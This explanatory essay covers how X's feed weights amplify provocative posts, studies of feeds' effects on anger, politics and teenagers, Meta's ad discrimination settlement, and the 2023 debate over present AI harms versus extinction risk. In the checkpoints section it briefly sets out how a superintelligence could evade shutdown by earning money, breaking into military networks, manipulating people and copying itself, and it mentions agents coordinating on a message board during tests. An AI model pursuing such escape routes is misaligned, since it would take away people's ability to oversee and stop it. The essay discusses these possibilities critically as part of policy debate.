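The insult ranks higher, although she is less than a third as likely to like it. The gap was wider under the weights Twitter published in 2023. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* cites an interpretation of the first version in which a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, or 54 likes. Twitter soon revised the weights, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new ones as 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply.

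The August 2026 code also adds 15 to the reply weight when two people follow each other and one of them writes an original post. The table shows how the same two posts score under different rules:

| Rules | Photograph | Insult |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's revised weights, 2023 | 0.235 | 0.705 |
| X, August 2026, ordinary weights | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| The same, with the insult from a stranger | 0.15 | 0.21 |
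| The same, with the photograph from a mutual follow | 0.30 | 0.21 |

In the last row the photograph wins, and the only change from the row above is the weight on replies to friends.

Predictions of dislike can also reverse the order, because a report has a weight of −234. With the ordinary weights, the insult leads by 0.13, so it loses that lead if the predicted chance that she will report it is about 1 in 1,800 higher than the chance that she will report the photograph. Provocative posts therefore do best under this formula when they start arguments without drawing complaints, and they are not guaranteed to win.

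X multiplies each of these weights by the predicted probability of a response, not by a count of responses, so a reply's weight of 5 does not mean that X values one reply as much as ten likes. Replies are also rarer than likes, so they need a larger weight to affect the total at all. Narayanan warned in 2023 that a post with twice the score won't necessarily reach twice as many people, since reach also depends on how users respond. Twitter could not publish its trained models or the data behind them without violating users' privacy. The code is enough to establish that an insult may outrank a better-liked post, but finding out how often that happens requires records from real feeds.

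In August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to a study of the feed by saying that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that provoke people into angry responses, and that X had known about the problem. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that X gave the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts the month before, which reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the change adds 15 to a weight of 5, which multiplies the weight by four.

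The size of the reduction comes from Bier's own account of an internal result. If he is roughly right, X greatly reduced a known problem by changing one number, which supports the claim that people could reduce some present harms now if they made the effort.

### What ranking puts in front of people

Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking, so a count of angry posts in people's feeds is weak evidence of the algorithm's effect. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared two feeds for the same person. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts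 each person followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

The researchers reported the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. Tweets in the algorithm's feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than tweets in the chronological feed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, an average tweet from the algorithm would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological tweets. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more hostility towards the other political side (0.24) and left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17).

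Participants valued the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06, but valued its political tweets less, by 0.18. In Twitter's internal tests, the same algorithm had made people spend more time on the platform. Engagement was therefore a poor proxy for what users said they wanted, at least in politics. The algorithm's selection also made readers angrier, sadder, more anxious and somewhat happier. The researchers had predicted only the increase in happiness.

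Milli and colleagues tested a possible remedy by taking the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and building a feed from the ten that person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the feed contained less abuse of the reader's own side but about as much abuse of the other side. Choosing tweets by what people say they want can therefore make a feed calmer while also showing them fewer tweets from their opponents.

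A small change avoided much of that problem. Participants could answer only yes, indifferent or no, so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, hostile content fell sharply and exposure to the reader's own side did not rise. The researchers had only 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected by Twitter's algorithm, so a platform with thousands of candidates might do better or worse.

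The study has other limits. It captured each pair of feeds at one moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because the ranking algorithm influences whom people follow and rewards authors for writing certain kinds of posts, so the study could underestimate the effects of ranking over several years.

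Bier was answering *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), which tried to explain why the feed differs from what people want. In September and October 2024, the researchers surveyed 715 American users on a standard scale of 19 values, including tolerance, dominance and hedonism, and collected two of each user's feeds. Posts from accounts people had chosen to follow broadly matched their values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that didn't.

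Replies seem to explain much of the gap. They made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts that conflicted with their values, and the algorithm appeared to learn more from replies than from more common actions. The pattern was stronger among Democrats. Epstein told 404 Media that he didn't know whether this was because X carried more right-wing content or because Democrats were more inclined to argue with it.

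Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes the result broadly, saying that users engage more with content they disagree with. Epstein's own account in 404 Media is narrower, since he found the meaningful mismatch in replies. If all engagement favoured posts users disagree with, X would have to replace its whole measure of success, but if the problem lies mainly in replies, it could keep the measure and change how it treats replies.

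This research was observational, so it can't prove that replies cause the mismatch. A mismatch also isn't always a harm. A person who values tolerance may want to know what intolerant people are writing, and may be glad to have argued with them. Epstein worries about the opposite problem, a feed that matches people's values so well that they never meet anyone who disagrees.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted their feeds to reflect, and a browser extension reordered the posts to match. The new order had no correlation with the engagement ranking. This is less alarming than the result from Epstein and colleagues, because it suggests that the feed ignores people's values rather than working against them. Either way, engagement is a poor guide to the values users would choose for their feeds.

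### Whether feeds change political opinions

A feed can make someone briefly angry without changing their opinions. During the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on experiments that measured lasting attitudes. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports one of these experiments, which included more than 20,000 users of each platform. The researchers gave some of them a chronological feed for about three months and left the others with the usual ranking.

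The people with chronological feeds spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Neither their political attitudes nor their hostility towards the other party measurably changed. In a companion experiment, researchers removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. Those users saw less political news, and the researchers again detected no effect on opinions.

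With samples that large, the experiments could have detected fairly small effects, so they are strong evidence that switching off the algorithm for one person for three months has little effect on that person's politics. But they don't show what would happen if a platform changed the feed for everyone. Milli and colleagues point out that users might then write different posts. Critics noted in 2024 that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the standard feed used for comparison may have been better than usual.

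Another possibility is that the algorithm had already influenced people before the experiment began. Long-time Facebook users would have already formed opinions and chosen accounts to follow, and switching off the ranking would not undo either. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this on X in 2023 by running two experiments at once. They switched the algorithm on for some users of the chronological feed and off for some users of the algorithmic one. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the experiments involved 4,965 active US users and lasted about seven weeks.

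Switching on X's feed algorithm made people use X more and moved some of their opinions to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues Republicans considered important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, according to an extract quoted in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) reports that views on the war in Ukraine also shifted. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

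Gauthier and colleagues also found a likely reason for the difference. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional news organisations. People who used the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists and kept following them after the algorithm was turned off, so their chronological feeds continued to show those activists' posts.

This is the best evidence so far that a working feed can change political opinions. It also makes the Meta studies less reassuring, since an experiment that only switches an algorithm off would miss a lasting effect of this kind. But it doesn't prove that Facebook's algorithm had such an effect. X in 2023 had a different owner, users and ranking system from Facebook in 2020, and the Meta experiments never switched the algorithm on for people who had avoided it.

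Those people may also be unusual. The algorithmic feed is X's default, so anyone on the chronological feed had chosen to switch, and might react to the algorithm differently from a new user who had never thought about it. The ranking system has also changed. X (2026) describes one built on a Grok model, so the figures from 2023 may be too high or too low for the current feed.

In the experiment, opinions on current issues shifted but party loyalty did not. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than the few weeks the experiment lasted. That is plausible, but the results are equally consistent with the feed never changing those identities.

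Whether the shift was harmful depends partly on one's politics. A Republican might think that people had come to worry about the right things. But people of any party, whether or not they like the result, can object that a private company changed people's opinions without telling them, and that a new owner could push those opinions in another direction.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of hostile posts more directly in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. For ten days before the 2024 US election, 1,256 X users browsed with an extension that used a language model to identify posts expressing hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. The extension moved these posts down in the feed for some participants and up for others.

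Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts became about two points warmer, and those who saw more became about two points colder. The researchers compared this with the change in American attitudes over roughly three years. Two points is still a small shift for one person, and the experiment can't show whether it would last or keep growing.

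This, together with the evidence that Twitter's ranking amplified hostility, makes it likely that engagement ranking contributes to dislike between the parties. Nobody can yet calculate the total effect, because the two studies involved changes in hostility of different sizes. Milli's team measured how much hostility the algorithm added in 2023, while Piccardi's team deliberately changed the amount in 2024. None of these experiments shows that feeds decided an election or caused the long rise in American polarisation.

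Piccardi's experiment also shows that outsiders can test a remedy on a live platform without the company's permission. A researcher who has a concern about X's feed can write a browser extension and recruit a thousand people to use it. This is an advantage of working on present systems, since nobody can run such an experiment on a superintelligence.

Billions of people have used ranked feeds for years, and researchers still disagree about whether the feeds change anyone's politics. These systems are easier to study because they already exist, but researchers haven't settled how much harm they do. This weakens the argument that harms from feeds should come first because future systems are unknowable.

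### How strong the evidence on teenagers is

The experiments above provide little evidence about adolescents. Milli's study included only adults, and parents and officials worry less about young people's politics than about depression, anxiety, poor sleep, eating disorders and self-harm. American plaintiffs have sued platforms over such harms, and European law requires large platforms to reduce them.

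Most of the research consists of surveys that ask young people how much they use social media and how they feel. Heavy users tend to report somewhat worse well-being. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

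A survey of all teenagers might find almost no average effect even if feeds badly hurt one in fifty and slightly cheered up the rest. A correlation between phone use and unhappiness also can't show which came first, since teenagers may turn to their phones because they are unhappy. *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024), a research review by the US National Academies, concluded that the evidence did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the population, but it described ways in which particular uses could harm or help particular young people.

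Even strong evidence that social media harms teenagers would not show that ranking causes the harm. The cause might be bullying in private messages, comparison with classmates, or lost sleep, all of which could also happen with a chronological feed. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers would have to give similar teenagers the same app with different feeds and follow their sleep and mood for months. An outside group could attempt this with a browser extension, but teenagers mostly use phone apps, where only the company can easily change the feed.

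The evidence on adolescents is weak because it leaves the size of the harm uncertain and rarely isolates the effect of the ranking software. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has expressed doubts about the wider evidence that recommender systems do serious damage, and those doubts are hardest to answer in the case of adolescents. A government could still act as a precaution, because children can't be expected to protect themselves and some restrictions impose little burden. But it would then be acting on an uncertain risk, as people who want to prepare for advanced AI ask it to do.

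### Adverts for jobs and homes

The harm from skewed adverts is easier to measure because researchers can compare the people who saw an advert with those who were eligible to see it. They don't have to decide what a good feed would look like, since a person who never sees a job advert is less likely to apply, and US law forbids discrimination by race or sex in housing and employment.

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience and a budget, but Facebook decides which members of that audience see the advert. Each time a space opens in someone's feed, advertisers compete for it in an automatic auction. The winner depends on the bid and on a prediction of how likely that person is to respond. If the model has learnt that men click more often on adverts for lumberjack jobs, Facebook will show such an advert mostly to men, even when the employer has asked to reach everyone.

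For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought adverts for various jobs and gave each the same budget and target audience, so that only the content differed. In the most extreme cases, adverts for timber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and adverts for jobs at taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black.

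Facebook reported the sex and location of the people who saw an advert but not their race, so the researchers used location to estimate the racial balance. They built audiences from North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, with white voters in some parts of the state and Black voters in others.

The skew might have arisen because men and women reacted differently once an advert began to run. To test this, the researchers made images almost completely transparent, so that they looked blank to people but software could still read them. These adverts went to audiences nearly as skewed as those for the visible images, so Facebook's systems must have been classifying the pictures automatically and predicting who would respond.

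This is stronger evidence than most research on feeds, because the researchers controlled what differed between the adverts and measured the outcome directly. But it doesn't show how many people missed a job or a home as a result. Someone who doesn't see an advert on Facebook may find the same vacancy elsewhere, and the audit measured who had the chance to apply, not who was hired.

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta for discrimination in housing adverts and settled the case the same day. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed but a trivial sum for the company. It also agreed to stop using a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and to build a system that would reduce the skew in who was shown housing adverts. Meta said it would extend the system to adverts for jobs and credit.

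Once enough people have seen a housing advert, Meta's variance reduction system estimates the balance of sex and race among them and compares it with the balance among the eligible audience. Meta doesn't ask users their race, so the system estimates the racial balance from surnames and areas of residence. It adds random noise to protect individuals' privacy. If the advert is reaching too few women, the system changes how much it bids in later auctions to bring the audience closer to the eligible one. It keeps measuring and correcting as the advert runs.

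The settlement set targets for variance, the gap between a group's share of the eligible audience and its share of an advert's showings. If half of the eligible audience is female, an advert that gives 58% of its showings to women has a variance of 8%, and one that gives them 62% has a variance of 12%. By the end of 2023, Meta had to bring the variance for sex to 10% or less on 91.7% of the housing adverts the agreement covered. For estimated race and ethnicity, it had to do so on 81.0% of them. An outside reviewer checked its compliance.

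There is no comparable target for anger in a feed, partly because people haven't agreed how much is too much. The advert case had a legal standard, a way to measure departures from it, an authority able to sue, and a technical fix that Meta could add without rebuilding its system. That case is the clearest evidence in this area that people understand some present harms well enough to reduce them.

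The remedy still has weaknesses. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found that the system reduced variance, but they criticised the settlement's choice of measure. The measure counts how many times an advert is shown, not how many people see it, so Meta could improve the figures by showing an advert ten times to one Black user instead of once to each of ten. Meta could also equalise two groups by showing the advert to fewer people in the favoured group, which would not help anyone find a home.

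In their tests, the system also raised the cost of reaching each person. An advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people, so the advertiser, not Meta, paid for the fairer distribution. The researchers tried another method that met the same goals at lower cost and reached more people in every group. Variance also turned out to be a proxy, since a company can meet a variance target without giving people much more access to housing.

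The settlement provided for court supervision until 27 June 2026. Temporary supervision is an awkward remedy because the incentive behind the skew persists. Meta still earns more when it shows adverts to the people most likely to respond, and a model trained on past responses will keep learning which groups those are.

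## The 2023 dispute over which harms come first

Housing adverts are the best argument for putting present harms first, because officials could measure the skew in who saw them and make Meta reduce it. In 2023, supporters of that priority had to defend it against prominent AI researchers and executives who were warning about human extinction.

### An open letter, a statement and the replies

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, but several of the paper's authors criticised the letter. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that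 some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

Timnit Gebru and her co-authors replied through DAIR (2023), the research institute she founded. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but complained that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would require companies to disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products produce.

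The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May, is a single sentence that calls for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Unlike the March letter, the statement makes no specific demand, and it does not rank extinction above present harms. In the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, urged governments to confront the risk while also dealing with immediate ones such as misinformation.

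*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published the next day, argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It said that if the signatories believed existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. If they didn't believe it, then by its reasoning the threat was less pressing than the war in Ukraine or climate change.

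That choice leaves out anyone who expects the danger in ten years and thinks preparing for it will take ten years. Work is urgent if it has to start soon, even when the harm is years away. Although Amodei signed the statement, he holds a position between the two, since he wants AI development slowed but not stopped.

In June the journal Nature published an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editorial's two main complaints were that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to develop AI and that it lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. Emily Bender, another of the "Stochastic Parrots" authors, and Alex Hanna similarly argued in Scientific American that AI companies' research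 reports direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

### Severity and the people already harmed

In its reply, DAIR names people it thinks should have a say in AI policy, such as gig workers struggling to pay their bills and workers who develop post-traumatic stress while filtering the output of AI systems. An official can find these people, ask what went wrong and check later whether a new rule has helped, which isn't possible with the victims of a catastrophe that may never happen.

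The usual reply is that a catastrophe would be far worse. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, answered the editorial with a rule from risk management: the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Both men had held senior posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They cited the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price and Connelly proposed that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI.

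The aviation figure is hard to apply. Airlines make 10 million flights in about a hundred days, but nobody knows what would count as one flight for AI, or how many there will be. A more basic limit is that the rule, which a later version of the essay condensed into the title *Big bang, low bar*, helps people decide whether they can ignore a danger, but not how much effort to take from other problems to deal with it.

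In July 2023, four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, published *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* in the magazine Noema. They compare the argument from severity to Pascal's Wager. On this argument, if extinction is infinitely bad, preventing it outweighs everything else, however unlikely extinction is. They note that people don't set priorities this way. Societies spend relatively little on deflecting asteroids, for example, because a large impact is improbable.

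But the argument doesn't depend on the loss being infinite. With eight billion people alive, the superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. A one-in-100,000 chance would still amount to 80,000.

Where the next grant should go depends on how much the money would achieve as well as how severe each harm is. In the invented example below, a foundation has one grant to give, and harm is measured in arbitrary units. The last two rows follow Cotton-Barratt's 1/*x* rule, so fifty times as much existing work makes the grant one-fiftieth as effective.

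| Use of the grant | Expected harm | Share the grant removes | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A present harm with a known remedy | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| AI catastrophe, with few people working on it | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 |
| AI catastrophe, with fifty times as much work under way | 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The expected harm from catastrophe is ten times as large in both rows, but the foundation should choose work on catastrophe only when that field is small. In 2015 Alexander could say that hardly anyone was working on AI risk. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, report that Open Philanthropy alone has since given $336 million to AI safety research. Neglect is therefore a weaker argument for working on AI risk than it was. Few people may still be working on particular parts of the problem, but the same can be true of remedies for present harms.

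Loi and colleagues, setting out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates the effects of algorithms, would object to the table itself. They argue that such calculations favour harms that are easy to quantify and leave out the view that benefits elsewhere can't make up for violating someone's basic rights. Someone with that view could put a small, certain injustice ahead of a large expected loss, and better forecasts would not change their mind because the disagreement is about ethics.

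### Mistakes that people can't learn from

A government that acts on a present harm can measure the result and try again. Richards and colleagues stress that the unknowns grow as people look further ahead, until planning becomes impractical. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if superintelligence poses an existential risk, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly.

Price and Connelly borrow two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas to show how institutions choose between kinds of error. Emergency departments test many healthy people with mild chest pain so that they rarely send home someone with a dangerous heart problem. Criminal courts acquit some guilty people so that they rarely convict an innocent one. Price and Connelly think AI policy should be more like the emergency department, because a missed danger could kill everyone.

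How much evidence a precaution needs depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. An electrocardiogram is cheap and does the patient little harm, so it makes sense to test people who probably don't need it. A duty to report accidents is similar. Banning open models is more like convicting someone of a crime, since it penalises people who may have done nothing dangerous. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to take precautions that impose little burden, even when the evidence is poor, but more burdensome ones need stronger evidence.

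Some present harms may also be hard to reverse. Loi and colleagues describe a chain in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weaker democracies fail to cooperate, and people cannot then deal with existential threats. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the broader argument that harms from existing AI systems could worsen several other existential risks. Price and Connelly agree that if algorithms designed to addict people are contributing to a mental health crisis, every other threat becomes harder to handle.

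If present harms do raise the risk of catastrophe in these ways, concern about extinction is itself a reason to reduce them. But nobody has measured how much a biased algorithm or an addictive feed adds to that risk, and the 2022 paper calls for estimates of the relative likelihoods. People who dismiss forecasts of AI catastrophe as speculation have the same reason to be cautious about this argument.

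### Who answers for the harm

DAIR's authors also worry that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts the blame from companies to machines. A warning about rogue AI can make the machine seem at fault, even though a company built or used it. A person who loses out because of a biased system may be able to complain to that company, and a regulator can fine it.

However, a rogue AI would also have a builder. Governments could make companies liable for what their AI agents do, and the companies that might build a superintelligence already exist. Accountability is a good reason to talk about developers instead of digital minds, but it isn't a reason to put present harms before future ones.

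Loi and colleagues think the emphasis on the distant future suits AI companies, because concern about superintelligence costs them nothing if AI stays controllable, and profits will no longer matter if it doesn't. This became harder to believe in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training and releases over safety, at a financial cost that Loi and colleagues did not anticipate. But the companies decided for themselves when to stop and restart, so DAIR's demand for outside accountability still applies.

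### Checkpoints on the way to superintelligence

Richards and colleagues give another reason why work on present problems might be enough. They argue that when one species has driven another to extinction, it has been by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by changing the environment. AI can't yet do any of these by itself. People supply its electricity and computer chips, so a superintelligence would have a reason to keep them alive until machines ran the mines, power stations, shipping and chip factories. It could kill many people if governments gave it control of weapons of mass destruction, but giving that control to a much less capable AI would be dangerous too.

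Each of these steps is a "natural checkpoint" where people could see the danger growing and intervene. Swoboda and colleagues collect simpler versions of the argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker responded to the idea of a malevolent doomsday computer by advising people not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off if an AI tried to exterminate them. By 2023 Schmidt was himself warning of an existential risk, though he meant people misusing AI.

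Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those before and after somebody builds a superintelligence. They doubt the later ones would work, because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks, manipulate people and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to shut it down. The earlier checkpoint is more promising, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to build it. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute had requested.

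Part of this reply infers too much from the definition of superintelligence. A system could exceed people at every intellectual task and still need somebody to repair a power station. Money and stolen passwords alone can't build a chip factory, so Richards and colleagues are right that physical dependence matters. They also considered whether an AI might manipulate people into doing the work, and recommended fighting the scams and misinformation that AI already produces.

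But an AI may not have to manipulate anyone. Companies have their own reasons to build data centres and automate factories, and each decision can look like ordinary business. Richards and colleagues are right that "data centers do not build themselves", but the people who approve them usually decide based on price and electricity supply. These approvals are useful checkpoints only if someone has the job of considering the danger and the power to refuse. OpenAI's staff had a chance to stop the tests before the Hugging Face attack, when they saw the agents' message board, but they let the tests continue. Rules that assign someone this job would make the checkpoints more useful, and people would have to write them before the danger was obvious.

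### Whether attention is a fixed budget

Even someone who takes both present harms and extinction seriously might want less talk of extinction if attention is scarce. Richards and colleagues point out that governments pass a limited number of laws each year and that researchers can't study everything. They claim that giving priority to existential risk may impair work on known risks, but that "the converse is not true".

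The asymmetry doesn't follow from scarcity. If a legislature has time for only one AI bill, a bill on facial recognition displaces one on extinction just as much as the reverse. Richards and colleagues also need to claim that solving present problems reduces the later danger. Their better example of a real conflict is limits on releasing open models, which might help keep a dangerous AI under control but could also make AI systems less transparent and protect monopolies.

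During the Covid pandemic, Scott Alexander had challenged the idea of competing worries about AI, after the economist Daron Acemoglu argued in the Washington Post for dealing with AI's current problems before hypothetical ones. Alexander applied the same form of argument to other subjects, such as worrying about the smaller wars going on today instead of nuclear war, or about people dying of pneumonia instead of preparing for pandemics. He thought people could make such arguments in theory but that nobody would.

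Readers of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, replied that people make such arguments all the time. One recalled articles from early 2020 telling people to worry about flu instead of Covid, which had infected only a few thousand people by then. This example shows that Alexander was wrong about how people argue, but also how badly the argument can fail.

Another reader proposed asking which resource is scarce. Philosophy students talking late at night can worry about any number of things, but time the US Senate spends debating one bill is unavailable for others. Most cases fall somewhere between these two, so whether concerns compete must be judged separately for newspapers, research grants and legislation.

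Swoboda and colleagues also examine the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. They list four effects that critics attribute to such talk: hype and investment grow, executives dominate policy debates, companies steer discussion towards the future, and politicians legislate for future AI. For each, they ask whether the effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from present harms. Investment in generative AI, for example, grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings of extinction.

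They note that California's governor vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks but signed several on deepfakes. They also cite evidence from the researcher Erich Grunewald that interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, held steady or grew, and that organisations working on it continued to receive funding. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that some may occur.

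Their evidence is suggestive at best. Interest in present harms may have grown because ChatGPT made people pay more attention to AI in general, and it might have grown faster without the warnings of extinction. Some of the examples also prove little. Google's chief executive, for example, called an image generator's biased pictures "unacceptable", but that doesn't show what his company tells legislators. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March letter, so readers have reason to check the argument carefully.

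AlgorithmWatch offers evidence for the other side. Loi and colleagues report that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and that Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the movement had access to an important office. To show that this access was a distraction, someone would have to identify work on present harms that the office dropped or never started because of it.

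### What extinction headlines do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested how these narratives affect ordinary people. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

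Participants in the first experiment rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. In the third, they rated capability, likelihood and impact. The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of how capable AI was of causing a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

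The next table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of *present* harms. The p-value, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
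| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven effects suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would have less impact, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. The only clear effect was in the first experiment, where the extinction headlines made people think AI *more* capable of causing present harms.

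This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But participants rated each danger on its own scale, so they could rate them all highly, while a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose among them. The experiments also measured opinions shortly after participants read a single set of headlines, while critics worry about years of coverage in which stories about extinction may replace stories about working conditions.

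*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also treats the result as evidence that individuals are not distracted from present harms, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Researchers could test this by comparing grants or committee hearings before and after May 2023, but they would also need to estimate what would have happened without the extinction statement.

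### The case for a coalition

Some participants objected early on to choosing sides. Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that taking those risks seriously was no reason to stop talking about present harms. Richards and colleagues regretted the split between researchers in "AI ethics" and "AI safety", and noted that leading figures in AI ethics had signed neither the March letter nor the May statement.

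AlgorithmWatch is more doubtful. Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously and that the two kinds of work could inform each other. But they think cooperation with longtermists breaks down because "one framework is designed to override the other". Longtermists hold that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions, and one who multiplies even a 1% risk by trillions of future people will always put that risk first. This is a fair objection to anyone who reasons this way, but many people who fear AI catastrophe expect it within their own lifetimes. They can care about it for the same reasons they care about a pandemic, and they can compromise on how much to spend.

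In 2026 the argument for a coalition became more about political strength than philosophy. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. A 2025 poll had found that existential risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that organised groups of voters will shape whatever Congress passes, so people worried about extinction need allies who care about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres.

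Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, expects such a movement to eventually drop the issue of existential risk. He also thinks popular demands such as a moratorium on data centres can make poor policy, and that a badly run campaign could damage experts' credibility, one of the safety movement's main assets. McCoy answers that the safety movement's concerns will be left out anyway if it stays away from politics. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, complains that the field rarely tries anything without firm proof that it will work. According to Transformer, nobody has figures showing that a broader movement would make AI laws easier to pass.

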